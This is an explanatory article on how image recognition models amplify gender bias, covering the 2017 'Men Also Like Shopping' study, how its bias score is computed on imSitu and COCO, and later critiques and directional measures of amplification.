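# Men Also Like Shopping: how image recognition models amplify gender bias in their training data, and how to measure and reduce it

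## The 2017 finding and the background it needs

Bias amplification is the tendency of a machine learning model to associate a group of people with an activity or object more strongly than its training data does. The standard example comes from *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which trained an image recognition model on photographs from the imSitu dataset. Men made up 33% of the people cooking in those photographs, and women made up the rest. In new photographs, men made up 16% of the people the model described as cooking, which is twice as far from an even split as in the training data.

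The photographs a model learns from are its training set. Each one comes with labels, which in imSitu are words chosen by human annotators, such as "cooking" for the activity and "woman" for the person doing it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output for those photographs comes close to the annotators' labels. Researchers call that output a prediction, even though it describes something already in the picture. A model can do well on its training photographs by partly memorising them, so researchers test it on a held-out set of labelled photographs that weren't used for training. imSitu has two held-out sets, a development set for trying things out and a test set for final results. Each contains 25,200 photographs, while the training set contains 75,702.

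The 33% comes from labels in the training set, and the 16% comes from predictions on a held-out set. Comparing them only makes sense if the two sets of photographs are alike, which Zhao and colleagues assume. If nearly all the cooks in the held-out set were women, even a perfectly accurate model would appear to amplify bias. Chance could also distort the result for any single activity, because imSitu's development set has only about 50 photographs per activity on average, and a handful of unusual ones could move a percentage by several points. The average over all the activities is much stronger evidence, and it also shows amplification, with existing skews growing by about 5 percentage points.

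The paper's abstract states the cooking result differently, in a way that is easy to misread. It describes cooking as "over 33% more likely" to involve women than men in the training set, and reports that the trained model raises the disparity to 68%. These figures are the women's share minus the men's share, roughly 67 minus 33 in the labels and 84 minus 16 in the predictions. The men's share in the training set also happens to be 33%.

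### Two datasets, two tasks

*Situation Recognition* (Yatskar, Zettlemoyer and Farhadi, 2016) introduced imSitu for a task in which a model names the activity in a picture and fills in its roles, such as who is doing it, to what, with what and where. In one example, a man (the agent) is clipping wool (the item) from a sheep (the source) with shears (the tool) in a field (the place). The verbs and their roles come from FrameNet, a dictionary in which linguists recorded the kinds of participants each English verb takes.

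The Allen Institute for AI's page *About imSitu* lists 126,102 photographs and 504 activities in the dataset. The photographs came from Google image search. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, first removed pictures that did not show the activity, and then three of them filled in the roles for each remaining picture. At least two of the three chose the same word for about 77% of roles, which is high given that they had some 80,000 words to choose from. Many of the activities, such as wagging, don't involve a human, so Zhao and colleagues dropped those and kept 212 activities and roughly 60,000 photographs.

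The 33% is therefore the share of men among cooks in pictures that a search engine returned for certain phrases and that paid workers then accepted. It does not come from a sample of people who cook in real life.

The second dataset, COCO, supports the simpler task of listing the objects in a picture. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, wanted cluttered everyday scenes and found that searching the photo-sharing site Flickr for one object at a time mostly returned uncluttered pictures of that object. Searching for pairs, such as "dog + car", worked better. On average, the resulting pictures contain 3.5 of the 80 kinds of object in the released labels.

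COCO's object labels do not distinguish men from women, so Zhao and colleagues took gender from the captions. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, had collected five captions for each photograph from workers told to describe all the important parts of the scene and skip unimportant details. The instructions did not mention gender. Zhao and colleagues labeled a photograph "man" or "woman" if any of its five captions contained that word, and discarded the photograph if the captions contained both. A photograph that all five workers captioned as "a skier" therefore has no gender label. Of the 80 kinds of object, Zhao and colleagues kept the 66 that appeared with a man or a woman at least 100 times in the training set.

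In both datasets, a gender label takes one of two values and records what a stranger saw in a photograph or thought worth mentioning. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and add that a system in real use would need a finer analysis.

### How a CRF scores labels together

The simplest way to label a picture is to classify the activity, the person and the tool separately. This ignores useful information, because the labels depend on each other. Sutton and McCallum (2010) illustrate the problem with text in *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields*. "New York" is a place, but "New York Times" is an organisation, and a program that classifies each word independently of the neighbouring labels will tend to get this wrong.

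A conditional random field, or CRF, scores whole combinations of labels. For imSitu, the probability of a complete description S of an image i is proportional to a product of scores:

$$p(S \mid i) \propto \psi(v, i) \prod_{(e,n)} \psi(v, e, n, i)$$

The first score measures how well the activity v fits the image. There is also a score for each role e and the noun n that fills it. This score depends on the activity too, so "spatula as the tool of cooking" and "spatula as the tool of painting" have separate scores. A neural network turns the image into a list of numbers, and each score is the exponential of a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant. The constant is the same for every image and lets the model learn that some combinations are common.

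Zhao and colleagues use the spatula to show why this helps. A thin grey shape in someone's hand could be many things, but if the rest of the picture looks like cooking, a spatula is a good guess. Yatskar and colleagues measured the benefit by comparing their CRF with models that predicted objects and activities separately from the same photographs. The CRF's top prediction for an object was right 72.7% of the time on the test set, compared with 64.1% for separate prediction. The gain for activities was smaller, 32.3% compared with 31.1%.

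The formula scores "woman as the agent of cooking" in the same way as any other combination, such as a spatula as the tool. Training pushes the woman's score up because women are the agent of cooking about twice as often as men in the training set. Suppose a photograph shows someone at a stove from behind, with no visible sign of their gender, and the score is 2 for a woman and 1 for a man. Every full description with a woman then scores twice as high as the same description with a man, so the model gives the woman a probability of two thirds. That matches the training data. But the model has to output a single description, so it outputs the one with the highest score, which has a woman in it.

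The COCO version gives gender an even larger role. It has one score for the person's gender and one for each pairing of that gender with an object, so it scores every object in the picture through its association with men or women. For example, a fork on the table can affect the model's prediction of the person's gender, and vice versa.

A model relies on such associations more often when the picture alone doesn't settle the answer, as was often the case for these models. The imSitu CRF was a strong system in 2016, but its first guess at the activity was wrong two times in three. Many of the combinations it had to recognise were also rare. *Commonly Uncommon* (Yatskar, Ordonez and colleagues, 2016) found that 35% of the development photographs required at least one pairing of noun and role with fewer than ten training examples, and that accuracy was lower on those photographs.

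### Skew, reproduction and amplification

People use "gender bias" for at least three different things here, and much confusion comes from running them together.

A dataset can be skewed regardless of whether anyone trains a model on it. In imSitu's training photographs of cooking, 33% of the cooks are men.

A model can reproduce the skew in its training data without amplifying it. If the CRF had described 33% of cooks as men, its output would have been exactly as skewed as its training data. Some measures of bias amplification, including the one in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), give such a model a score of zero. The paper warns that a zero does not mean the predictions are unbiased, since they are still as biased as the labels. A negative score means the model has reduced the skew.

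Or a model can enlarge the skew, which is what happened when 33% became 16%. This is amplification.

Training data alone cannot explain why a model amplifies bias. The usual defence of a biased model, that it only reflects its data, is accurate when the model reproduces the bias in the data, whether or not that excuses it. Here, however, the data contain 33% men and the model's output contains a smaller share. The skew in the data may determine the direction of the bias, but something about the model or its training must make it larger. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) provides similar evidence from image generators. It trained several generators of different depths on one collection of faces, 58% of them female. The shallowest produced women and men in nearly the training proportions, while deeper ones exaggerated the female majority. Because the generators shared the same training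 data, the data cannot explain the difference between them.

A perfectly accurate model would show no amplification. It would return the annotators' own labels, so its share of male cooks would match the share in the held-out photographs. Wang and Russakovsky draw attention to this in *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) because many other fairness measures behave differently. Demographic parity, for example, requires a model to give a label at the same rate to each group, so a perfectly accurate model fails it when the true rates differ. Reducing amplification does not require a model to give wrong answers.

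A perfectly accurate model would not amplify bias, but short of that, the more accurate of two models can be the one that amplifies more. Imagine 100 photographs of cooks seen from behind, 67 of them women and 33 men, with no visible clue to gender. A model that guesses "woman" at random 67% of the time reproduces the skew and is right about 56 times. A model that always answers "woman" is right 67 times, but it labels all 33 men as women. Zhao and colleagues note that for simple yes-or-no classifiers, training for accuracy alone on lopsided data can produce a model that always gives the majority answer. Zero amplification does not guarantee accuracy either, since a model that mistakes ten men for women and ten women for men gets the totals right but mislabels twenty people.

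Measuring amplification has the practical advantage of requiring no agreement on what share of cooks should be men. Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision*, describe it as a notion of bias that does not depend on a prior idea of parity. The drawback is that the training data become the standard, so a model that matches a badly skewed dataset shows no amplification. For this reason, Wang and Russakovsky consider the measure less suitable for deciding whether a system distributes resources fairly.

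### The paper and its reception

Jieyu Zhao, Tianlu Wang, Vicente Ordonez and Kai-Wei Chang, then at the University of Virginia, wrote "Men Also Like Shopping" with Mark Yatskar of the University of Washington, the first author of the imSitu paper. The title refers to one of imSitu's activities, shopping, whose photographs show mostly women. They presented the work in Copenhagen in September 2017 at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing. Although the paper is about photographs, the models' output is words, and the scheme of verbs and roles comes from linguistics. Besides its finding, the paper offered a way to measure bias and a remedy called RBA (Reducing Bias Amplification), which adjusts a model's predictions so that gender ratios stay near those of the training set.

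*Men Also Like Shopping*, by Zhao and colleagues, won the conference's Best Long Paper Award and is among the ten most cited papers from that year's meeting. Dehdashtian and colleagues credit it with the first use of the term "bias amplification". The models it tested are long out of date, but researchers still study whether newer kinds of system amplify bias. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025), for instance, is about whether captioning models write captions that are more biased than the human-written ones they learned from.

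Someone checking a model for this effect first counts how often each activity or object appears with men and with women in the training labels. They then make the same count on the model's predictions for held-out photographs and measure any increase in skew. If there is one, they look for the cause, choose a remedy that acts on the data, the training or the predictions, and then measure bias again, along with accuracy.

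## Counting gender skew and calculating its growth

Calculating the 2017 measure takes only counting, subtraction and an average. The hard part is getting the gender labels right, because any error in them affects every later figure.

### Labelling gender

imSitu's annotators had already named who performs each activity, so Zhao and colleagues took gender from the agent role. A photograph of serving counts for men if the agent is a man and for women if the agent is a woman. If the agent has a neutral label, the photograph counts for neither. The customer's gender makes no difference.

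COCO doesn't label roles. A gender label taken from the captions applies to the whole photograph, so every object in it counts as appearing with that gender, even if the person isn't using it. These counts miss differences in how men and women interact with objects. *REVISE* (Wang, Narayanan and Russakovsky, 2020) presents a tool that searches image datasets for skews, and reports an example from OpenImages, another large photograph collection. Church-style organs appear there with men and with women at rates that don't differ significantly, but the men tend to be playing them while the women are often just nearby.

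Zhao and colleagues' filters leave 212 activities and 66 kinds of object. The minimum of 100 appearances for each COCO object is meant to exclude objects that have little to do with people, but it also avoids unreliable percentages, such as one based on only ten photographs.

*Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) tested how good gender labels taken from captions are by comparing them with labels made by hand. (This is Dora Zhao, not the Jieyu Zhao who led the 2017 paper.) Three Mechanical Turk workers marked each of the 28,315 people large enough to judge in COCO's 2014 validation photographs as male, female or unsure. Each photograph got the label of the largest person in it, unless someone of the other gender was more than half that size.

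The 2017 caption rule gives a gender to 5,413 of the validation photographs. It contradicts the hand labels in only 1.4% of them, but Dora Zhao and colleagues found that no single gender label was reliable in another 32.3%, for example because the person was too small or the photograph showed both men and women. The rule correctly labels 3,591 of the 10,780 photographs that could be given a gender by hand, or a third. Adding words such as "girl" and "gentleman", ignoring small people and changing how many captions must mention a gender all helped, but every version remained inaccurate, incomplete or both.

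Missing labels do little harm if they go missing equally often for men and women with the same object. Guessed labels are more worrying, because the guesses may all favor the same gender. Wang and colleagues looked at people who had a gender label even though they covered fewer than 1,000 pixels or a face detector couldn't find their face. Of these people, 69% were labeled "male" in OpenImages and 77% in COCO, using the 2017 caption labels. The ratio also varied by scene, from 4.5 male labels for each female one in outdoor transport scenes to 1.2 in shopping and dining scenes. Wang and colleagues conclude that annotators default to "male" when they can't tell someone's gender, and that they also use the surroundings to guess.

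This is probably right, but the 69% and 77% overstate the effect because COCO contains more men than women. Among the larger people whose gender the 2021 annotators could settle, about two thirds were men, so even perfect labels for the unidentifiable people might have been about 67% male. The ten-point difference between 67% and 77% is a better estimate of the effect, though still a rough one, because the two groups of people differ. Some people without a detectable face may also be identifiable from behind.

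Wang and colleagues recommend deleting gender labels where nobody could determine the gender. This is sensible, but the deletions can themselves shift the skew. According to the extended version of *REVISE* (2020), men in COCO take up about 27% of the picture on average and women about 14%, so a rule that removes people who appear small will probably remove more women than men. It is worth computing the bias score both with and without the doubtful labels.

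The datasets behind most current models are too large to label by hand. LAION-400M, for example, contains 400 million captioned images from the web. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) automatically labelled about 200 million people in it as male, female, mixed (for a bounding box that contains people of different genders) or unclear. They left out anyone whose box was less than 30 pixels on either side, because below that size automatic labels matched human ones less than 90% of the time. They trained their classifier on examples where three separate models agreed, except for some "mixed" examples, where two were enough.

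Two people then checked 648 of the images. The classifier never labeled a man as a woman or a woman as a man, but it sometimes used clothing to assign a gender to someone who was mostly hidden, where the checkers chose "unclear". It labeled 42% of the people in LAION-400M as men and 35% as women.

The "unclear" option matters a great deal when a model does the labelling. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, generated over 800 pictures of people at work with no visible sign of their gender, and showed them to four models that take images and text. Three of the models used neutral wording almost every time they were asked for a description, but when the models were asked to guess "male or female", they usually answered male, even for jobs that women mostly do. They called 88% to 97% of the hairdressers male,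 although 92% of American hairdressers are women. A labelling prompt that allows only two answers would therefore count people of unclear gender mostly as men, which hides some skews toward women and exaggerates skews toward men. These were small open models from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones may guess less readily, which a few hundred ambiguous photographs are enough to test.

As the extended *REVISE* paper states, an annotator cannot see gender, even when the person is in plain view. A two-way label also has no place for people who are neither men nor women. The alternative is to ask the people photographed. For *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) collected 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, who gave their consent and reported their own pronouns, in six categories. A dataset like this can reveal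 how often a model's label of "man" or "woman" conflicts with the pronouns a person reported. It can't replace the gender labels in a bias amplification check, because half of that calculation uses the model's training photographs, and nobody asked the people in them about their gender.

### Computing the bias score

The bias score of an activity or object $o$ for a gender $g$ is

$$b(o,g) = \frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g'} c(o,g')}$$

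where $c(o,g)$ is the number of photographs in which $o$ appears with gender $g$, and the sum on the bottom runs over all the genders in the labels. Suppose 300 training photographs of cooking have an agent labelled as a man or a woman, and 99 of them are men. The score for men is 99/300, or 0.33, and the score for women is 0.67. With two genders the scores always add up to 1, so one of them is enough. An activity leans toward whichever gender has more than half.

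By this count, 64.6% of imSitu's activities lean male, and men's average share in those activities is 0.707. Zhao and colleagues call this roughly three men to one woman, though 0.707 is closer to 2.4 to one. In 46.95% of activities, one gender has a share of at least 0.7. Driving, shooting and coaching lean heavily toward men, while shopping, microwaving and washing lean toward women.

A larger share of objects lean male in COCO, but the skew is less steep. The men's share is above one half for 86.6% of objects, with an average of 0.65, and it reaches 0.7 for 37.9% of them. Tennis rackets, snowboards and boats appear mostly with men, while knives, forks and spoons lean toward women.

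Much of COCO's male lean reflects the fact that more of its photographs show men than women. In the hand labels by Dora Zhao and colleagues, 47.4% of photographs are labeled male and 21.0% female. An object with no connection to gender would therefore have a men's share of about 0.69, so an average of 0.65 looks unremarkable. The dividing line of one half doesn't adjust for this base rate, one of the flaws that later measures try to fix.

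### Computing mean amplification

Write $b^*$ for the bias score in the training labels and $\tilde b$ for the score in the model's predictions on held-out photographs. The 2017 measure is

$$\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{g}\;\sum_{o\,:\,b^*(o,g)>1/2}\left[\tilde b(o,g)-b^*(o,g)\right]$$

where $|O|$ is the number of activities or objects. In words: for each activity, find the gender that has more than half of the training photographs, subtract its share in training from its share in the predictions, and average the results. An activity with an exact even split adds nothing to the sum but still counts in $|O|$. An activity that the model never predicts with a man or a woman has no score at all, because the bottom of the fraction is zero, and whoever does the calculation has to leave it out and say so.

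The prediction counts use the model's own labels for both activity and gender. A photograph of someone washing dishes that the model labels "woman cooking" adds one to the count of women cooking.

Here is the calculation for three activities whose figures appear in the 2017 paper.

| Activity | Men's share, training | Men's share, predictions | Majority gender in training | Its share, training | Its share, predictions | Growth |
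|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0.33 | 0.16 | women | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| Serving | 0.402 | 0.122 | women | 0.598 | 0.878 | 0.28 |
| Tuning | 0.878 | 1.00 | men | 0.878 | 1.00 | 0.122 |

The three growths add up to 0.572, so their mean is about 0.19. Zhao and colleagues found a mean growth of 0.050 across all of imSitu's activities on the development set. The widely quoted examples are therefore extreme, with almost four times the average growth.

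A mean of 0.050 is a growth of five percentage points in one gender's share, while the abstract's 33% and 68% are gaps between the two shares. When one share rises, the other falls by the same amount, so the gap grows by twice as much. Doubling the mean to ten points makes it comparable with the abstract's figures.

Only 45.75% of the activities showed any amplification, but the average across all activities was still 0.050. The others contributed zero or less to that average, so those that showed amplification must average at least 0.050/0.4575, or about 0.11.

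For 154 of the 212 activities, the predicted gender ratio on the development set differed from the training ratio by more than 0.05. Only 97 activities (45.75%) moved toward the majority gender, so at least 57 must have moved away from it by more than 0.05. Because the ratios shifted in both directions, the shifts partly cancel in the mean.

Some of this movement is bound to be chance. If a share $p$ comes from $n$ photographs, its typical chance error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a men's share of 0.33 and the development set's average of about 50 photographs per activity, the error is 0.066. A change of 0.05 for one activity is smaller than this error, while the change of 0.17 for cooking is more than two and a half times as large. Even extreme results can arise by chance. If a model described only 20 people as tuning something and assigned their genders at random in the training proportion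 of 87.8% men, it would still label all 20 as men about 7% of the time. With 212 activities, a few such results are likely.

For COCO's development set, Zhao and colleagues give a mean amplification of 0.036 in the text and 0.032 in the results table, without explaining the difference. The discrepancy hardly matters, because switching to the test set, where the figure is 0.040, changes the result by about as much. imSitu's figure falls from 0.050 on the development set to 0.042 on the test set, so the two datasets are nearly equal there. They also report in the text that 65.67% of objects showed amplification. That percentage matches 44 out of 67 objects but no whole number out of 66, so anyone reproducing the result will probably be off by one somewhere.

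Amplification was concentrated in activities and objects that were already heavily skewed in the training data. Activities with a training share above 0.7 for one gender had a mean amplification of 0.072, and objects above that level had 0.081. Since these skewed activities make up 46.95% of the total and the mean across all activities is 0.050, the less skewed ones average about 0.03. The same calculation for COCO gives less than 0.01 for the less skewed objects, so almost all of the growth there comes from the heavily skewed ones. For example, keyboards and computer mice each rose by more than 0.10 toward men, and knives, forks and spoons moved further toward women.

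### Checking the evaluation photographs

All of these figures depend on Zhao and colleagues' assumption that the held-out photographs have the same gender ratios as the training set. This assumption is unnecessary for imSitu and COCO, because their held-out photographs are also labeled. Computing the bias score on those labels gives a third number to compare with the scores from the training labels and the predictions. For instance, if men made up 40% of the cooks in the held-out labels, a prediction of 16% would be 24 points too low instead of 17.

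Matching gender ratios is still not enough if the photographs themselves differ, because a model can pick up hints about gender from almost anything in a picture. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022) describes an experiment in which a classifier had to work out a person's gender when a solid rectangle hid the person completely. On COCO it reached an AUC of 70.8%, which is the chance that it ranks a random picture from one gender above a random picture from the other, so guessing would give 50%. Using only the average colour of the whole image, which is three numbers, gave 58.0%. A model might therefore behave quite differently on two sets of photographs that have the same share of male cooks but different kitchens.

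In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) investigated how much such hints distort bias scores. They used four gender-labelled photo collections that researchers commonly use to test models: COCO-gender (with the hand labels from 2021), FACET, MIAP and PHASE. They excluded photographs showing more than one person.

First they measured how well each kind of hint predicts gender. They sampled equal numbers of photographs of men and women and trained a separate classifier on each kind. The object classifier used only a list of detected objects, the background classifier used the photograph with the person blacked out, the colour classifier used the image shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, and the lighting classifier used the brightness of each pixel in that small image. The table gives each classifier's accuracy; chance is 50%.

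| Collection | Objects | Background | Colour | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-gender | 76.3 | 60.9 | 56.3 | 51.0 |
| FACET | 70.6 | 62.1 | 57.0 | 49.9 |
| MIAP | 73.3 | 58.3 | 57.5 | 51.7 |
| PHASE | 81.3 | 66.3 | 68.0 | 60.1 |

The object list predicts gender best in every dataset. It may do better than the background partly because it can include things the person is wearing or holding, which the blackout hides. Lighting barely predicts gender except in PHASE, which makes it a useful control for the second part of the study.

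Hirota and colleagues altered the photographs slightly and checked whether the models' bias scores changed. They shifted the hue, changed the brightness, blacked out 10%, 20% or 30% of the objects, or blurred the background. None of this should affect a judgement about the person's gender, and human viewers still gave the original gender label at least 99.5% of the time, even with the strongest changes.

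The scores were not the 2017 measure. For six models that answer questions about images, Hirota and colleagues asked things like "Is the person in this image selfish?" and took the share of "yes" answers for men minus the share for women. For five models that match images to text, they searched with neutral phrases such as "A photo of a doctor" and measured how far the top 1,000 results departed from an even gender split. They then expressed the effect of each alteration as a percentage of the original score:

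$$\Delta = 100 \times \left|\frac{M_{\text{original}} - M_{\text{altered}}}{M_{\text{original}}}\right|$$

Blacking out a tenth of the objects changed the score of LLaVA-OneVision, one of the question-answering models, by 20% on average over the four collections, and that of a version of CLIP, one of the image-matching models, by 17%. Even the mildest background blur changed LLaVA-OneVision's score on COCO-gender by 166% and that of another model, mPLUG-Owl3, by 175%. Changes in lighting usually changed the scores by less than 10%. Removing some of the objects also changed how the models ranked. On FACET, Qwen2-VL went from the least biased of the models compared to the second most biased.

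Hirota and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks largely measure how models react to the surroundings and are unreliable as measures of gender bias. The evidence supports a weaker claim. The percentages are large partly because the original scores are small. LLaVA-OneVision's 166% change is an increase in the gap from 1.1 to 3.0 percentage points, both in favour of women. A difference of two points is enough to reorder models that were nearly tied, so the warning about rankings is still valid, but it wouldn't make a heavily biased model score as fair. Blurring the background also widened this gap, when it should have narrowed it if the background had been creating the bias.

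The link between the hints and the distortions is also weaker than it would be if hints about gender were the only cause. The correlation between how much a feature reveals gender and how much it shifts the results was 0.31 for the question-answering models and 0.54 for the image-matching ones. Objects reveal gender much better than backgrounds do, but the most extreme shifts came from blurred backgrounds. Some of the effect may come from showing a model an odd-looking picture. All of the question-answering models were fairly small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Hirota and colleagues note that larger ones may react differently.

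They point out that removing every hint from a set of photographs is hopeless, since nobody can label and balance all the colours and backgrounds. They recommend publishing $\Delta$ next to the bias score. In their example, a model with a score of 0.05 that changes by 10% is more reliably unbiased than one with a score of 0.03 that changes by 50%. They also suggest combining the two numbers into one, $\text{Bias} \times (1 + \alpha\Delta)$, where the user chooses $\alpha$. This is less helpful, because with $\alpha = 1$ the two models get 0.055 and 0.045, which ranks the less stable model as better. The formula gives the same ranking as their example only if $\alpha$ is above 2. Reporting the two numbers separately avoids this problem.

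It is easy to run the same test on the 2017 measure by blacking out some of the objects in the held-out photographs, running the model again and recomputing the mean amplification. But the result has to be interpreted differently, because the 2017 COCO model is designed to score objects and gender together, and its reliance on the objects is part of what the measure is meant to capture. A large change would suggest that much of the amplification comes from the objects around the person.

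## Choosing a measure that does not mislead

The 2017 measure can show a decrease in gender skew when the model has increased it. *Directional Bias Amplification*, by Angelina Wang and Olga Russakovsky, found a case of this in the COCO predictions that Zhao and colleagues released with their 2017 paper. It raises three objections to the measure and proposes a replacement. Other researchers have since proposed several more measures. Most fix a real problem, but some create new ones.

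### Three objections to the 2017 measure

The first objection is that the measure covers only groups with more than an equal share of an activity, so it can miss changes in the others. Suppose the activity appears in 40 of the 50 training photographs of group A, 10 of the 50 of group B and 20 of the 30 of group C. A model then labels group A perfectly, never predicts the activity for group B and always predicts it for group C. This exaggerates the differences between the groups, but the measure gives zero because group A still accounts for 40 of the 70 photographs that the model labels with the activity.

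With only two groups, a change in one group's share always changes the other's, but the measure can still give different scores to equal distortions. If the data contain only groups A and B, group A accounts for 40 of the 50 photographs that show the activity, a share of 0.8. One model wrongly removes the activity from the ten photographs of group B that show it, so group A's share becomes 40/40 and the score is 0.2. Another model wrongly adds the activity to the ten photographs of group A that lack it, so the share becomes 50/60 and the score is 0.033. Each model makes ten errors and widens the gap between the two groups' rates from 60 to 80 percentage points.

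The second objection is that the measure ignores the base rate. COCO has about 2.5 times as many photographs of men as of women, so the overall men's share is about 0.71. The men's share for ovens is 0.56. The 2017 measure treats ovens as a male object because 0.56 is more than half, although men appear with ovens less often than expected from their overall share (in 1.03% of photographs, against an expected 1.29%). The model lowered the men's share for ovens by 0.10, which increased the real skew toward women, but the measure counts this as a 0.10 reduction in bias. The same mistake affects the many COCO objects with a men's share between 0.5 and about 0.71.

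The third objection is that the measure mixes two kinds of error. The men's share for keyboards rose from 0.70 in the training labels to 0.83 in the predictions. The model could be wrongly adding keyboards to photographs of men, or wrongly labelling people photographed with keyboards as men. Wang and Russakovsky used the true labels to separate the two. Among photographs of men, the model predicted a keyboard in 0.20%, while 0.32% really had one, so it was predicting too few keyboards. Among photographs with a keyboard, it labelled 78% of the people as men, when 70% were. The problem was in the gender predictor, and work on the object detector would not have fixed it.

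About half of the eight-point rise for keyboards could come from the model predicting "man" too often in general. It predicted "man" for 75.6% of photographs, when the true figure was 71.2%. Correcting this excess with a different decision threshold was enough to bring the 2017 score for COCO close to zero. The men's share for keyboards, 0.70, is also roughly the base rate, so keyboards had hardly any association with men to begin with.

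### Measuring each direction separately

The replacement, directional bias amplification, produces two numbers. Gender-to-task amplification looks at whether the person's gender distorts the predicted activity or object, and task-to-gender amplification looks at the reverse. Both use the same average over all pairs of a gender $g$ and an activity or object $o$:

$$\frac{1}{|G|\,|O|}\sum_{g}\sum_{o} s(g,o)\,\Delta(g,o)$$

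Here $|G|$ and $|O|$ are the numbers of genders and of activities or objects. The sign $s(g,o)$ is $+1$ if $g$ and $o$ appear together in the training data more often than they would if they were unrelated, that is, if $P(g,o) > P(g)P(o)$. Otherwise it is $-1$. This takes care of base rates. It also means that a fall counts as amplification when the association was negative to start with. (The original formula uses an indicator that is 1 or 0 in place of $s$, which comes to the same thing.)

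The difference $\Delta$ depends on the direction:

$$\Delta_{\text{gender-to-task}} = P(\hat o \mid g) - P(o \mid g)$$

$$\Delta_{\text{task-to-gender}} = P(\hat g \mid o) - P(g \mid o)$$

A hat marks a prediction, and the vertical bar means "among photographs with this true label". The first line compares how often the model predicts cooking among photographs of women with how often those women are really cooking. The second measures how often the model predicts a woman among photographs of cooking.

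The measure takes only the sign from the training set and everything else from the held-out photographs, so it doesn't rely on the 2017 assumption that both sets have the same gender ratios. However, someone has to label the held-out photographs, whereas the 2017 measure requires only the model's predictions for them.

Suppose a held-out set contains 150 photographs of men, 45 of them cooking, and 50 photographs of women, 30 of them cooking. The training set has the same proportions. Women are more likely to be cooking (60% compared with 30% of men), so the sign is $+1$ for women and $-1$ for men.

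| Direction | Photographs | Share counted | True labels | Predictions | Δ | Sign | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-to-task | 150 men | Cooking | 45/150 = 0.30 | 30/150 = 0.20 | −0.10 | −1 | 0.10 |
| Gender-to-task | 50 women | Cooking | 30/50 = 0.60 | 40/50 = 0.80 | +0.20 | +1 | 0.20 |
| Task-to-gender | 75 cooking | Men | 45/75 = 0.60 | 36/75 = 0.48 | −0.12 | −1 | 0.12 |
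| Task-to-gender | 75 cooking | Women | 30/75 = 0.40 | 39/75 = 0.52 | +0.12 | +1 | 0.12 |

Gender-to-task amplification is 0.15, the mean of 0.10 and 0.20. Task-to-gender amplification is 0.12. Suppose that 28 of the 70 photographs the model describes as cooking also get the label "man". The men's share falls from 0.60 in training to 0.40 in the predictions, so the 2017 measure is −0.20. This indicates a large reduction in bias, even though the model amplifies bias in both directions.

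The gender-to-task difference depends only on the balance between two kinds of error: missing an activity and wrongly adding it. For the men in the table, the model misses cooking 15 more times than it wrongly adds it. For the women, it wrongly adds cooking 10 more times than it misses it. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) applies this breakdown to automated marking of students' work, with English-learner status in place of gender and a high score in place of the activity. Amplification arises there when the model gives more undeserved high scores to the other students and withholds more deserved ones from English learners. The difference can also hide errors, because a model that wrongly adds cooking to 20 women and misses it in 20 others has a difference of zero.

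The two results, 0.15 and 0.12, do not show that the first kind of amplification is stronger. Wang and Russakovsky warn against comparing the two directions with each other, and advise comparing models only within one direction and on one dataset. The directions are hard to compare because gender-to-task values are almost certain to look tiny for rare objects. For example, the rate at which the model predicted keyboards for men fell by more than a third, from 0.32% to 0.20%, but the difference is only 0.0012. The corresponding shift in gender predictions was 0.08.

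The sign is also unreliable when the association in the training data is close to zero, as it is for keyboards. A few more photographs of men or of women could turn amplification into reduction. Listing such objects separately is safer than including them in the average.

Measuring amplification in either direction still requires correct labels, and some tasks have none. Wang and Russakovsky tested a language model, FitBERT, that fills blanks in sentences about people with various occupations. For the same model outputs, task-to-gender amplification was 0.137 if they assumed that "he" and "she" should be equally common, 0.037 if they took the ratios from Wikipedia, and −0.125 if they took them from American employment statistics. They also examined COMPAS, which predicts whether defendants will reoffend. It showed almost no amplification between two racial groups, although its rate of false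 alarms differed greatly between them.

### Hiding the people

If gender-to-task amplification measures what it should, it ought to fall when the people in the photographs are hidden. Wang and Russakovsky trained the VGG16 network to predict gender and the same 66 objects as in the 2017 study. They used three versions of the COCO photographs: the originals, copies with a noisy mask over the people, and copies with a full mask. The table shows the average of five training runs for each version, with 95% confidence intervals.

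| Measure | Original | Noisy mask | Full mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 measure | 0.0101 ± 0.0040 | 0.0141 ± 0.0080 | 0.0193 ± 0.0055 |
| Gender-to-task | 0.0009 ± 0.0017 | −0.0042 ± 0.0014 | −0.0051 ± 0.0019 |
| Task-to-gender | 0.0267 ± 0.0127 | 0.0425 ± 0.0089 | 0.0491 ± 0.0092 |

(Some text copies of the paper lose the two minus signs in the middle row, which makes it look as if all three measures rise. The paper's own caption describes a fall.)

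Gender-to-task amplification falls, as expected, when the model can't see the person. It goes below zero because the model has less chance to connect objects with gender, so its object predictions differ less between men and women than the true labels do. Task-to-gender amplification rises because the model still has to predict a gender and can use only the surroundings. The 2017 measure also rises, which Wang and Russakovsky call misleading.

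The predicted genders and predicted objects probably did become more closely tied, which is what the 2017 measure is meant to detect. But the measure would mislead someone who wanted to know whether hiding people stops gender from influencing the object detector. The experiment is good evidence for measuring the two directions of amplification separately. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effects, because the intervals for the noisy and full masks overlap in every row, and the interval for gender-to-task amplification with the original photographs includes zero.

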